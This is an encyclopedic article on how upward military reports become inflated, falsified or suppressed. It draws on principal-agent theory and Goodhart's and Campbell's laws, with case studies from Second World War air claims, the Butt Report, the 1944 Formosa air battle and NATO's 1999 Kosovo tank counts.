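# Falsified and inflated reporting up the military chain of command

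## What superiors learn from reports, and how reports go wrong

A chain of command is the line of superiors and subordinates in an armed force along which orders go down and reports go up. An upward report is any account a subordinate unit gives its superiors of what it did, has or holds, such as the enemy soldiers it killed, the trucks that run or the village it took yesterday. Senior commanders see very little of this themselves, so they plan from what their subordinates report. They also judge their subordinates by these reports, which gives an officer with bad news a reason to make it sound better than it is.

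Documented cases of misreporting range from the air battles of the Second World War to the war in Ukraine. Some people made honest mistakes counting in the dark or at high speed, while others inflated a figure, made up an event or kept quiet about one.

### From the patrol to the theatre

Suppose that an infantry company, a hundred or more soldiers under a captain, sends nine soldiers out at night to learn whether the enemy holds a river ford. Normally, the sergeant who led the patrol tells the captain what happened, and the captain writes a report for the battalion, which consists of several companies under a lieutenant colonel. Battalion staff officers combine this with the other companies' reports and send a single report to the brigade. The brigade does the same for the division, which reports to the headquarters for the whole theatre of war, in many armies through a corps. By then, the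 report includes the patrol at most as part of a total.

Much of this reporting uses standard forms, and *U.S. Army Report and Message Formats* (U.S. Army, 2007) is an entire manual of them. The form for a commander's situation report, as reproduced in Army Study Guide's *Commander's Situation Report [SITREP]*, has one line for the unit making the report and another for the unit it describes, since a headquarters may report on another unit. An older manual, the U.S. Army's *The Armored and Mechanized Infantry Brigade*, contains a matrix of who submits each report, to whom, by what deadline and by what means. It also instructs units to report on request or "by exception", which means only when a significant change has raised or lowered their combat capability. Reporting by exception spares headquarters a lot of reading, but it leaves subordinates to decide what counts as significant, and superiors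 who receive no report can't tell whether nothing happened or nobody reported it.

Reports have to be summarised on their way up the chain because a senior commander can't read them all. *Command and Control*, a U.S. Marine Corps doctrine manual, gives a rule of thumb that one person can effectively command between three and seven subordinates. If each commander has four subordinate units, a division has four brigades, 16 battalions and 64 companies. If every company sends out two patrols a night, that makes 128 patrol reports by morning. Removing a level of command would speed things up, the Marine Corps notes, but each remaining commander would have more subordinates to keep track of.

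Each summary leaves something out, and expressions of doubt tend to be dropped early. For example, a sergeant might tell his captain, "Two of them went down, I think, but it was dark." The captain writes "two enemy killed, probable". The battalion's table has a column for enemy killed but none for "probable", so the battalion records two. If a mortar crew in the next company fired at the same spot and claimed the same two men, the battalion's total is four, even though no one has lied yet.

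Decisions at every level depend on these reports. A battalion commander uses them to decide whether to send a company across a ford. A brigade commander has perhaps one battalion in reserve and will send it where the reports look worst. Division planners remove a target from the list once it is reported destroyed, so no aircraft attacks it again. Theatre commanders and their governments use the totals (enemy losses, ground held, units fit to fight) to judge whether the strategy is working or needs more troops.

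Superiors also use the same reports to make decisions about the people who send them. A lieutenant colonel considers a captain's reports when writing the captain's appraisal, and a promotion board that has never met the captain relies on that appraisal. Most of the trouble starts because the account of the ford serves both as intelligence about the enemy and as evidence of how good the captain is at his job.

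The problem recurs at every level. The Marine Corps describes each commander as belonging to two teams, as the senior in one and a subordinate in the other. A captain who questions his sergeant about a report must then write one for his own superior. If the sergeant's account is flattering, the captain has less reason to challenge it than he would if he were its last reader.

### Principals and agents

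The economist Stephen Ross (1973) defined an agency relationship as one in which one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, in some domain of decisions. In the case relevant to military reporting, the principal delegates a task and the agent carries it out with knowledge that the principal lacks. A captain is the agent of his battalion commander and the principal of his sergeant.

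Arrow (1984) observed in *The Economics of Agency* that delegation becomes an interesting problem only under uncertainty, particularly when the principal and agent have unequal information. In the case economists have studied most, the principal can't observe what the agent does, and the outcome depends partly on the agent's action and partly on other things. If effort alone determined the result, the principal could infer the effort from the result. Superiors can rarely do this in war, because a patrol that crept all the way to the ford and a patrol that slept in a wood may both come home with no casualties and nothing much to show.

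Arrow called this first type hidden action. He called the second type hidden information, in which the agent has observed something that the principal hasn't. The principal may see what the agent does and still be unable to tell whether it was the right thing to do. In his example, factory managers in a planned economy know their factory's capacity better than the planners do and may understate it to get an easier quota. An army unit likewise knows the state of its own trucks better than its superiors do, but an officer who expects praise for working trucks is tempted to overstate how many work.

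Superiors sometimes check reports by going to look for themselves. In a fictional scene in the Marine Corps manual, an intelligence officer brings pages of printouts to a briefing, and the colonel arrives soaking wet from a visit to his forward battalions. But a colonel can visit only a few places in a day, and his presence changes what people do there. The evidence may also be gone before he arrives, because the enemy has carried off its dead or retaken the hill. Information from neighbouring units and personal contacts helps more. The Marine Corps wants reports to travel by these routes as well as up the chain, and it values the informal channels for their redundancy. A captain will find it harder to report falsely that a ford is clear if the company next door can see it.

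A superior who distrusts his subordinates may instead ask for more reports. The Marine Corps observes that organisations marked by distrust tend toward "detailed command", in which information goes to the top for a decision and exact orders come back down. Where false reporting is the problem, this probably makes it worse, because the distrusted officers fill in the extra forms.

The economic theory fits armies imperfectly. Arrow acknowledged that the models he surveyed describe rewards as money, whereas people also work for standing and reputation, and superiors judge executives on criteria that nobody could have written down in advance. A captain is not paid for each enemy casualty, but he wants a good appraisal and perhaps a medal, and he may want above all to avoid the conversation that follows a bad report. Formal models of when an agent will misreport also start from the assumption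 that the agent knows more than the superior.

### Error, inflation, falsification and suppression

Return to the nine soldiers at the ford.

In the first version, they open fire on two figures by the water, see both drop, and report two enemy dead. But the two men had thrown themselves flat and crawled away. The report is an honest error, because the sergeant who gives it to the captain and the captain who writes it down both believe it.

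In another version, the patrol finds one body on the bank after the firing stops, and the sergeant reports three. The fight was real, and only the number of bodies is false. This is inflation, which means knowingly making a reported figure or rating look better than the facts.

Suppose instead that the patrol stops a kilometre short of the ford and waits in a wood until it is nearly light, and the sergeant then reports that they reached the ford and found it empty. This is falsification, because he knows that what he reports did not happen. It may be the most dangerous of the four here, because the battalion could rely on the report and send a company across.

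Finally, suppose the patrol does its job well. It reaches the ford and finds the enemy dug in on the far bank, and the sergeant tells the captain. But the captain assured battalion yesterday that the crossing was clear. His morning report truthfully covers ammunition, the weather and a successful patrol, but leaves out the enemy. The captain, without any help from the patrol, has committed suppression, which is the withholding or softening of information that a superior should receive.

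Overclaiming, which means reporting more damage to the enemy than occurred, can fall under more than one of these kinds because it can be mistaken or deliberate. It includes both the two men who crawled away and the two bodies that never existed. Headquarters can't tell one from the other from the number alone. To call a wrong figure inflated, an investigator needs evidence of what the reporter knew at the time, such as an earlier draft, a witness or a second set of books. Many disputes over military figures are about that evidence, since both sides may accept that the number was wrong but disagree about whether anyone knew.

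The kinds of misreporting overlap in practice. A sergeant who hears "two" from one soldier and "four" from another and passes on "four" has perhaps not lied, but he might have chosen differently if nobody above him cared about the total. One figure can also contain several kinds of misreporting, as when a patrol makes an honest mistake, a captain rounds the number up, and a staff officer passes it on without its caveats.

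### Measures that become targets

A battalion commander wants a safe river line and a weaker enemy. He can't observe either directly, so he counts things he hopes reflect them, such as patrols sent, bodies found, or days without an attack. Social scientists face the same difficulty with health and poverty, and *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* describes an indicator as a set of statistics that can stand in for something not directly measurable. When superiors reward an indicator in place of the outcome they want, it becomes a proxy measure.

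A proxy measure can fail even when every report is accurate. If the colonel praises companies for the number of patrols they send, captains will send more patrols but make them shorter and keep them to safer paths. The colonel will then have an accurate count from which he can no longer learn much about the river.

Two well-known laws describe this, and people often treat them as one. The more famous is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist. He recalled in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that central banks trying to control inflation in the early 1970s began to set targets for the money supply. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that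 year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant it as a joke with a little evidence behind it. His paper, reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), is about British monetary policy and its troubles after 1971.

The version of Goodhart's law that most people quote was written later, by others. Hoskin's *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996) gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), on audit in British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the now-familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She claimed much more than Goodhart, who described a statistical relationship that fails under pressure, even if nobody cheats.

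Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, wrote in 1976 that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ...". He added that the indicator would also become more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell counted these as two laws, one about the number and one about the work it measures. His example of police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a force solves, shows both. Burglars caught in the act could get lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which they probably hadn't committed. This inflated the clearance rate, and it meant that the courts were lenient to the burglars who confessed to the most crimes. Another of Campbell's examples was the American body count in Vietnam.

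Campbell probably had the idea first, since versions of his law go back to 1969, and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, gives him priority. According to Manheim, Campbell was concerned with participants who exploit a metric, while Goodhart was concerned with inferences that fail when the rules change. Manheim adds that a measure can become less reliable even when nobody reacts to it. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the best few players among very tall people are unlikely to be the tallest. Likewise, a general who picks the battalion with the highest claims is partly picking the one whose guesses happened to run high. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, argue that the name covers several distinct kinds of failure.

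Goodhart's law and Campbell's law are tendencies rather than strict laws. Goodhart said that he had only limited observation to go on, and Campbell called his own evidence mostly anecdotal. Some figures hold up well even under heavy use. Campbell's comparison of votes and the census in Chicago may help explain why some figures are more reliable than others. The vote count had elaborate precautions and the census had few, yet people trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census to decide anything.

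Goodhart added that the authority that sets a target often wants to show that the target has been met, so it may ignore manipulation it notices. The same applies in armies, where a colonel is supposed to check his captains' figures but has an incentive not to when his own appraisal depends on them.

### What to ask of a case

Four questions help analyze a particular case. The first is what superiors rewarded, which often differs from what they ordered. A commander may demand in writing that reports be accurate but promote the officers who report the highest numbers, and subordinates will notice that their careers depend on the numbers.

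Independent verification means a check by someone who gains nothing from a favourable report. An inspector from another command may qualify, but the next officer up the chain usually doesn't. It also matters whether the check was possible before the commander had to act on the report. Enemy records that open after a war come too late for that, though they can settle arguments among historians.

A false report might be exposed by an audit, a soldier who talks, or an attack that runs into troops who, according to the report, didn't exist. False reports that nobody exposed are missing from the record, so the known cases can show how misreporting works but not how common it is.

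The harm from a false report can sometimes be measured fairly directly in money or lives. More often the report was one of several influences on a bad decision, and the commander might have made the same decision if he had known the truth. Attributing a loss to the report requires showing that someone relied on it and would otherwise have acted differently.

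## Air combat and bombing claims in the Second World War

Air forces in the Second World War usually overcounted the enemy aircraft they shot down, which were hard to count because they fell at great speed, often into cloud, into the sea or behind enemy lines. Historians can work out the size of the error by comparing each air force's claims with the enemy's own records of its losses, many of which survived the war. Most of the airmen who made incorrect claims seem to have believed them.

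### Three gunners and one fighter

Suppose a German fighter attacks a formation of American bombers from behind, and gunners on three of the bombers fire at it. The fighter catches fire, rolls over and drops into cloud. Each gunner sees it burn while he is firing and is too busy aiming to notice the others shooting, so all three report a fighter destroyed.

After the bombers land, intelligence officers question the three crews separately. They ask each gunner for a witness, and each has one because his crewmates also saw the fighter burn. The witnesses establish that a fighter went down, but nobody checks whether the three crews are describing the same one, so the formation's total is three.

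An officer could look for duplicates by matching the time, height and position of each claim. But gunners remembered these details only roughly after a long fight, and two fighters that fell a minute apart would look like one. An officer who merged claims too freely would deny someone credit for a real victory.

If two more fighters fly through the formation and dive away trailing smoke, two gunners might claim each of them, even though both pilots level out below the cloud and fly home. The formation would then have claimed seven fighters when the Germans had lost one, with everyone reporting what he thought he saw. Airmen sometimes claimed victories in fights where no aircraft were lost. In one fight over northern Australia on 2 March 1943, Allied and Japanese pilots each claimed three aircraft, but neither side had lost any.

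### What counted as a victory

Air forces had rules to limit inflated claims. Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, who led the Royal Air Force's Fighter Command in the Battle of Britain, described the British procedure in his official despatch in The Gazette. Intelligence officers questioned pilots individually after combat, and the total included only claims they recorded as "Certain", not those recorded as "Probably Destroyed" or "Damaged".

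The U.S. Eighth Air Force, which flew from Britain, counted an enemy aircraft as destroyed if someone saw it crash, break up in the air or disappear in flames. It also counted an aircraft if the entire crew bailed out, or if troops captured it after it came down on friendly territory. Under these rules, the burning fighter in the example above would be counted three times.

On paper, the Luftwaffe, the German air force, had very strict rules for confirming victories. It required film or a witness to the aircraft's final destruction or the pilot's escape by parachute, and a claim with neither counted only as a probable. Two pilots could not share a victory. Yet German archives show that the Luftwaffe approved about 90 percent of the claims it received until the system broke down in 1945. Pilots with established records sometimes had unwitnessed claims approved, and two pilots sometimes received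 credit for the same aircraft.

Japanese navy commanders questioned each airman as soon as he returned and sent the results to their superiors, as Vice Admiral Shigeru Fukudome recalled in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute (1952).

These rules dealt mainly with whether an aircraft had gone down. They were less effective at catching duplicate claims, and the officers who applied them belonged to the same air force as the claimants. Wrecks were better evidence, but an air force could count them only where its own side held the ground.

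### Claims against German records

The RAF's most famous victory claim came on 15 September 1940, when the Luftwaffe attacked London in daylight. Pen and Sword's *WWII* gives the British claim as 176 aircraft destroyed by fighters and at least nine hit by anti-aircraft guns, or 185 in all. The RAF Museum's *Citizen Airman 2* puts the claim at 183 and the actual German loss at 56, or more than three aircraft claimed for every one lost.

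Over the whole battle, from 10 July to 31 October, the RAF claimed 2,692 aircraft, while German records show 1,733 lost and 643 damaged. That is about 1.6 claims per loss, half the rate of 15 September. The rate was probably higher that day because more fighters were shooting at the same bombers.

Dowding had allowed for some overstatement by pilots and for cases where two fighters fired at the same aircraft without knowing it. He thought these errors were offset by enemy aircraft that his pilots had only damaged but that never got home. He called his figures "an honest approximation" and added, "Judging by results, they are perhaps not far out." The German records don't support him, since a count of lost aircraft should already include those that crashed on the way home. By "results" he presumably meant that the RAF had won, but it could have won with far fewer kills than it claimed. After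 the war Philip Noel-Baker, the minister responsible for the RAF, stressed that Fighter Command had made its claims in good faith.

German pilots were no more accurate than British ones. On 18 August 1940 they claimed 147 British aircraft and the RAF claimed 144 German ones, but the true losses were 68 British and 69 German, according to the RAF Museum's *The Hardest Day*. Overclaiming probably did the Germans more harm, because they could not safely invade until they had beaten Fighter Command and needed to know how much of it was left. By the end of August they were beginning to believe their own figures, according to *RAF wins Battle of Britain*, and their pilots became disillusioned as Spitfires and Hurricanes kept appearing.

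Bomber gunners could overclaim by much more. On 9 October 1942, the Eighth Air Force sent more than 100 heavy bombers across the Channel for the first time, to attack factories at Lille in northern France. Arthy's *Inside Stories USAAF ‘HEAVIES’* describes the raid as an important opportunity for the Eighth to show that the four-engined bomber could win the war. Air War Publications reports that 14 of the 24 Liberator bombers in one group turned back early. German fighters attacked the weakened formation over Lille. Many bombs missed the target and fell on crowded districts of the city, killing civilians.

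A newspaper report of the official announcement, *U.S. BOMBERS' BIG RAID*, credited the bombers with 48 enemy aircraft destroyed, 38 probably destroyed and 19 damaged, for the loss of four bombers. B-17 Bomber Flying Fortress' *Lille Fives* puts the gunners' claims at 56 destroyed. The Eighth Air Force later revised its figures, and American Air Museum's *VIII Bomber Command 14* lists 25 destroyed, 38 probables and 44 damaged. Nearly half of the aircraft announced as destroyed had apparently been moved to the damaged column. The revised figures therefore still had the gunners hitting more than 100 German aircraft, while the Luftwaffe recorded one loss.

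President Franklin Roosevelt repeated the gunners' claims in a national broadcast, and *Lille Fives* gives them as one reason the Allies judged the raid a success. If a formation really could shoot down about 50 fighters while losing four bombers, it might be able to fight its way to Germany without an escort, but 500 RAF fighters had escorted the bombers at Lille.

### The Butt Report

Night bombing produced a different kind of error. In 1941, British crews had to find blacked-out towns using the stars, calculations of speed and direction, and any river or coast the navigator could make out. They bombed what they took for the target, saw fires and reported an attack. A paper for the British Cabinet covering that summer claimed that "a large proportion" of the RAF's bombs were hitting their targets.

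David Bensusan-Butt, a young economist, checked this claim. He was an assistant to Frederick Lindemann, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser. Some bombers carried cameras that photographed the ground as the bombs fell, and Butt compared the places in the photographs with the places the crews said they had attacked. The photographs dated from 2 June to 25 July 1941, according to Back to Normandy. War History Online's *Revealing the Ineffectiveness of Early British Night-Bombing Raids* reports that they came from over 100 raids and more than 500 individual flights. Butt counted a bomber as having reached its target if it came within five miles, a generous standard, since a circle of that radius covers nearly 80 square miles.

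He reported in August that only one in three of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target had come within five miles of it. The proportion was two in three over the French ports, one in four over Germany, and one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. Two in five got within five miles at full moon, but only one in fifteen at new moon. This pattern suggests that the crews were lost and didn't know it, because moonlight would have made little difference if they had been making up their attacks.

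Later accounts give different figures for how many bombers got close to their targets. War History Online says one in five of the crews that reported success did, which conflicts with Butt's own figure of one in three. One in five may be the share of all bombers sent out, including those whose crews never claimed to have reached the target. Military Wiki's *Butt Report* puts that share at only about five percent. That is hard to reconcile with one in three, because it would mean that just 15 percent of the crews sent out had claimed an attack.

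Senior RAF commanders argued that Butt's statistics were faulty and commissioned another report from the Directorate of Bombing Operations. Using the damage that German bombs had done to British cities, its staff calculated in September that 4,000 bombers could destroy the 43 German towns with more than 100,000 people. They estimated what bombs do to a town once they hit it, but Butt's point was that most of the bombers hadn't found the town. Studies after the war supported him. Forty-nine percent of the bombs that Bomber Command dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 fell in open country.

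Unlike the comparison with German loss records, Butt's check came while the RAF could still change how it navigated. Butt also worked outside Bomber Command and had nothing to gain from finding that its bombing was accurate.

### The Formosa air battle

By the autumn of 1944, Japan had lost the Mariana Islands and most of its carrier aircraft, and it planned to meet the next American invasion largely with land-based aircraft. Fukudome commanded the navy's Second Air Fleet, on Formosa (now Taiwan) and in southern Japan. He relied most on the T Attack Force, named T for "typhoon" because it trained to attack American carriers in storms and total darkness.

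Half of the force came from the army. The army crews had trained over the sea for two to six months, though the navy thought the task required at least three years of training, and Fukudome admitted that virtually none of them could tell one type of ship from another. The naval crews were not much better, and many told him when asked that they had never seen a submarine.

On 12 October, the 17 aircraft carriers of the U.S. Navy's Task Force 38 began attacking airfields on Formosa, ahead of the American landing on Leyte in the Philippines. Fukudome watched the first fight from his command post. He saw aircraft falling in flames and clapped, believing his fighters were winning, but then looked more closely and realised that the falling aircraft were all his own. He had started the day with 230 fighters and lost about a third of them in the first attack. By the third attack, none could take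 off.

His bombers and torpedo planes, meanwhile, attacked the American fleet. On the 12th, 101 aircraft flew in daylight, and their crews claimed hits on two carriers, "though dubiously". About 400 aircraft flew on the 14th and 170 on the 15th, but most of them never found the Americans. The reports of a great victory came from the T Attack Force, which sent out about 30 aircraft on each of three nights from the 13th.

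Fukudome later explained how this happened. Crews took destroyers for cruisers, often took cruisers for battleships, and sometimes took battleships for carriers. In the dark, the flash of a ship's guns could look like a direct hit. He thought the crews had repeatedly attacked the same ship and reported it as several, and the staff then added up the claims. Each crew might have been describing something real, like the three gunners in the example.

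Fukudome recalled that Imperial General Headquarters in Tokyo announced the sinking of 12 ships of cruiser size or larger and said Japanese aircraft had "otherwise destroyed" another 23. The Daily Wire, a commentary site, says the announcement claimed 11 carriers and two battleships sunk. Newspapers abroad reported the growing claims. On 17 October, *HALSEY’S FLEET* reported Japanese claims that nine carriers had been sunk or damaged and that the Americans were "in flight". The next day, *GREAT AMERICAN AIR VICTORIES* reported Japanese broadcasts claiming between 40 and 52 warships sunk or damaged. Tokyo radio compared the victory with the defeat of the Russian fleet in 1905, and Prime Minister Kuniaki Koiso told the nation that the American offensive had suffered "a sledge-hammer blow".

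The Americans had lost no ships. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-038-2* describes the damage they suffered. A torpedo crippled the heavy cruiser *Canberra* on 13 October and killed 23 men. Another hit the light cruiser *Houston* the next day, and a third hit her while she was under tow, but both cruisers survived. A Japanese bomber crashed onto the carrier *Franklin* and slid off into the sea, causing minor damage. Japan lost 179 aircraft in 761 flights against the fleet, and about 150 more in the air and on the ground at Formosa.

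Fukudome saw at once that the T Attack Force's report was exaggerated. He had studied earlier claims statistically, and estimated that the true result was about a third of what the crews reported. The real figure was less than a tenth. His lower estimate may not have reached Tokyo. Captain Shuzo Kuno, who commanded the T Attack Force, had radioed his report directly to Imperial General Headquarters and the Combined Fleet, Japan's main naval command, when he sent it to Fukudome.

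On the morning of the 15th, Admiral Soemu Toyoda, commander of the Combined Fleet, ordered an all-out pursuit of the Americans. Vice Admiral Kiyohide Shima set out from Japan with two heavy cruisers and some destroyers. Admiral William Halsey, the American commander, was hoping for this and using his two crippled cruisers as bait. But Shima soon concluded that the pilots' claims were wildly inflated and turned back. On the 16th, Fukudome's reconnaissance aircraft reported that the American fleet had suffered only slight damage.

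The claims had already settled a dispute about where to defend the Philippines, according to *The Japanese Reaction*, in the U.S. Army's official history. Imperial General Headquarters had wanted to fight the decisive battle on Luzon, the main northern island, and only delay the Americans elsewhere. The 14th Area Army, which defended the Philippines, agreed. Its superior, the Southern Army, wanted to fight wherever the Americans landed, because the Americans could turn any island they captured into an air base for attacking Luzon. News of the reported victory off Formosa convinced all the commands that the time had come to finish off the Americans, and Tokyo ordered the decisive battle on Leyte. General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who had to fight it, had taken over the 14th Area Army only on 5 October, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*.

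According to Business Insider, Task Force 38 reached the Philippines on 17 October with all its ships. This should have disproved the claims, but Japan went ahead anyway. In the naval battle of Leyte Gulf, from 23 to 26 October, it lost four carriers and three battleships, and had too few aircraft left to protect its fleet. Even then, the Japanese thought the battle had been roughly a draw, and they kept sending troops to Leyte.

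The false victory report caused only part of this. Its clearest effect was on the ground campaign, because it led the commanders who had wanted to wait on Luzon to fight on Leyte instead. Toyoda, however, said after the war that he had risked the fleet because losing the Philippines would cut it off from either its fuel or its ammunition and make it useless. That reasoning didn't depend on any American losses off Formosa. The Naval History and Heritage Command blames much of the shortage of aircraft on a decision by Toyoda's chief of staff, Vice Admiral Ryunosuke Kusaka, to commit them before the invasion, which he made in response to the American attacks rather than any claims of success.

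### When error becomes inflation

A gunner who claims a fighter that someone else shot down has made an error. Fukudome thought that some of his airmen exaggerated deliberately, because men "aspiring to fame" were likely to do so. But he couldn't say which ones, and a crew that wants to have hit a carrier may honestly believe it saw one. A claim is inflated only if someone knows it is untrue, which is easier to show for headquarters staff than for aircrews.

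German communiqués are a fairly clear case of deliberate exaggeration. From the middle of 1943 and through 1944, they often overstated Allied bomber losses, by as much as a factor of two. The Luftwaffe did not use those figures when it credited its pilots with victories, so somebody must have known that the two sets of numbers differed. The Japanese announcement about Formosa is harder to judge. Business Insider says that Japan's leaders lied to the public, but the order to fight on Leyte suggests that many of them believed the announcement. If headquarters had known that the American carriers were intact, it would have had little reason to abandon its plan for Luzon.

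Fukudome's conduct falls between the two. He believed about two-thirds of the claims were false, and he used the reconnaissance report of the 16th to hurry his move to the Philippines. In his U.S. Naval Institute article, he does not mention trying to correct the figure in Tokyo. If he did not try, he withheld a doubt that his superiors needed to hear.

He explained that he had accepted the claims because the airmen described what they had seen and supported it with evidence, and he had "no concrete ground" for rejecting a claim unless he could identify a duplicate or a mistake. He knew from his statistics that most of the claims were wrong, but not which ones. An officer can reduce the total by a rule of thumb, but he then has to defend a guess against eyewitness accounts.

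The people who received these figures also had reasons to want them. The Eighth Air Force was trying to prove the value of its bombers, and Japan's leaders had gone months without a victory. Germany and Japan could have compared their claims with the number of enemy aircraft and ships that kept arriving. But that evidence came in gradually, and an officer who raised it would have been disputing a victory his superiors had already announced.

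## Bomb damage claims in Kosovo in 1999 and after

From 24 March to 9 June 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia to make its president, Slobodan Milosevic, end a campaign of killing and expulsion against ethnic Albanians in the Serbian province of Kosovo. NATO fought only from the air, so it had no soldiers on the ground to count wrecks, but it had cockpit video, drones and satellites, which air forces lacked in the Second World War. Even so, estimates of how many Yugoslav tanks it destroyed ranged from 13 to 120, and officers and journalists were still arguing about them a year later.

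### How analysts assess a strike

A battle damage assessment is an estimate of what an attack destroyed. It starts with the pilot's mission report, which gives the place, the target, the weapon and the apparent result. Analysts then look for other evidence of the strike, such as film from the aircraft, photographs from a drone, spy plane or satellite, or a report from a forward air controller, who in Kosovo was another pilot who found targets and directed aircraft to them.

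All of this evidence has gaps. Haun, who flew 28 missions over Kosovo in an A-10 ground-attack aircraft, described them in *Attacking Fielded Forces* (2019). His Maverick missiles sent him a picture of the target only until launch, so the film could show what he had aimed at but not what he hit. He called a mission report "at best an informed guess" and claimed a kill only three times, when he had seen a direct hit and further explosions. A photograph taken the next day is also ambiguous, because an empty patch of ground may mean that the enemy towed away a wreck, drove off an undamaged tank or never had a tank there.

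Anti-aircraft guns and shoulder-fired missiles kept most NATO aircraft above 15,000 feet, according to *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (Lambeth, 2001). From that height, a tank looks about as big as a grain of rice does from fifteen feet away. Clouds made targets even harder to see, covering at least half the sky for 72 percent of the campaign, according to *Disjointed War* (Nardulli, Perry and colleagues, 2002), a study for the U.S. Army by the research institute RAND.

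The Yugoslav army took advantage of this by building decoys. *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (Dejevsky, 2000) describes how the army protected one bridge by stretching plastic sheeting across the river 300 metres away, which NATO pilots "destroyed" many times. Black logs on old truck wheels passed for heavy weapons. According to Haun, pilots did not always mind hitting decoys, because they had plenty of bombs and few targets and would rather waste a bomb than let a real tank escape. But each decoy reported as a tank inflates the count unless someone catches the error.

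In 2010, Haun went back to Kosovo to check some of his own reports. On 8 April 1999, he had fired at a self-propelled gun (an artillery piece on tracks, which looks like a tank) in a small convoy and watched it burst into flames. Two brothers from the village confirmed the hit and said that Serb or NATO troops had later towed away other damaged vehicles nearby. On 12 May, he and two Turkish pilots had bombed a long metal barn after he found tank tracks leading to it from freshly dug earthworks. He had not seen a tank, but he counted the strike as a success for over a decade. The farmer's family told him that the tanks had left the day before the bombing, and that the barn had held a tractor, a car and 60 sheep.

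American officials had already quarrelled over tank kills in the 1991 Gulf War. General Norman Schwarzkopf's headquarters wanted aircraft to destroy about half of the Iraqi armour in and around Kuwait before his ground troops attacked, and it relied on pilots' claims to judge progress. According to Air Force Magazine's *True Blue* (2000), each claim needed support from cockpit video or other imagery. Army staff also cut A-10 pilots' claims to a third, a rule of thumb like the one Fukudome had used off Formosa. Before the ground attack, the CIA told the White House that it could still confirm only a fraction of the headquarters' total. The CIA worked largely from satellite photographs, and its count may have been too low, since a tank with a small hole in its roof can look intact from space.

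### From 120 tanks to 93

NATO's supreme commander in Europe, the American general Wesley Clark, saw the Yugoslav army as the source of Milosevic's power and wanted to attack it. His air commander, Lieutenant General Michael Short, preferred fixed targets such as power stations because dispersed troops were hard to hit. Clark overruled him. Politicians in Washington were pressing Clark for good bombing results because they badly wanted to avoid a ground war.

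DVIDS's *Allied Force Chief Cites Success*, a U.S. military news report, credited NATO with destroying six tanks on 22 April alone. Analysts who reviewed the records after the war could validate strikes on only 11 tanks for the whole period up to 30 April. On 23 May, President Bill Clinton claimed that NATO had damaged or destroyed a third of the 1,100 armoured vehicles thought to be in Kosovo.

On 10 June, Defense Secretary William Cohen and General Henry Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, presented the totals in the first row of the table below. Shelton's chart did not show whether the vehicles had been destroyed, damaged or only attacked, but Cohen spoke of "destroying" more than half of the artillery and a third of the armour. Six days later the Yugoslav commander in Kosovo, Lieutenant General Nebojsa Pavkovic, put his losses at 13 tanks. He was not a reliable witness,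 since he also claimed to have shot down 47 NATO aircraft, although NATO had lost only two to enemy fire. But a reporter who drove 400 miles through heavily bombed areas found nothing to contradict his low figures for equipment losses, according to The Independent's *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato*.

Clark sent a team of about 30 specialists, who visited 429 places in July and found 26 wrecks that pilots would have reported as tanks. Of these, 14 were tanks and 12 were self-propelled guns. The Air Force then had Brigadier General John Corley produce a fuller assessment, for which 200 people worked for nine weeks on 1,955 mission reports. Clark and Corley presented the assessment to the press on 16 September.

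| Count | What it covers | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Shelton, June 1999 | Vehicles and guns hit, which Cohen called destroyed | about 120 | about 220 | up to 450 |
| Pavkovic, June 1999 | Losses he admitted | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| Clark and Corley, September 1999 | Strikes with supporting evidence | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Survey team's draft, August 1999 | Wrecks still in Kosovo | 14 (26 with self-propelled guns) | 18 | 20 |

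The tank figures for June and September include self-propelled guns, so the fair comparison is between 93 and the 26 wrecks found. The Independent's *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* reported how Corley's staff had classified the 181 strikes on tanks that pilots reported. The survey team had found wrecks for 26, and other evidence supported 67 more. Another 19 were duplicates, nine were decoys, and the staff could not confirm the remaining 60.

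The accuracy of the count therefore depended on the 67. Corley included a strike in what he called a count of "successful strikes" if at least one other source, such as cockpit video or a forward air controller, supported the pilot's report. This was a reasonable test of whether a pilot had attacked something that looked like a tank, but a weak one of whether he had destroyed a tank.

### The argument over the survey

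In May 2000, *Newsweek* published the figures from the survey team's draft and accused the Pentagon of burying it. Barry (2000), in *The Kosovo Cover-Up*, reported that Clark at first pressed for an accurate count and ordered the team out of its helicopters to walk the ground. When the team still found few destroyed tanks, he told them, "I don't believe it." Corley's staff did no new fieldwork and arrived at numbers much closer to the June figures. According to Barry's NATO sources, Clark's British deputy and German chief of staff privately advised him not to accept the new numbers.

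In *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000), published in Air Force Magazine, Stephen Aubin made the Air Force's case that Newsweek had misunderstood the draft. The team had gone to Kosovo to study how well the weapons worked, and its deputy leader, Lieutenant Colonel Michael Duvall, told Aubin that it had looked only at "what equipment was remaining". Some of the sites were three months old by then. Because armies routinely recover damaged vehicles, Aubin believed the team had found only those too badly wrecked to be worth taking. He also denied that anyone had suppressed the draft, which the Army, the Navy and congressional auditors had been able to read.

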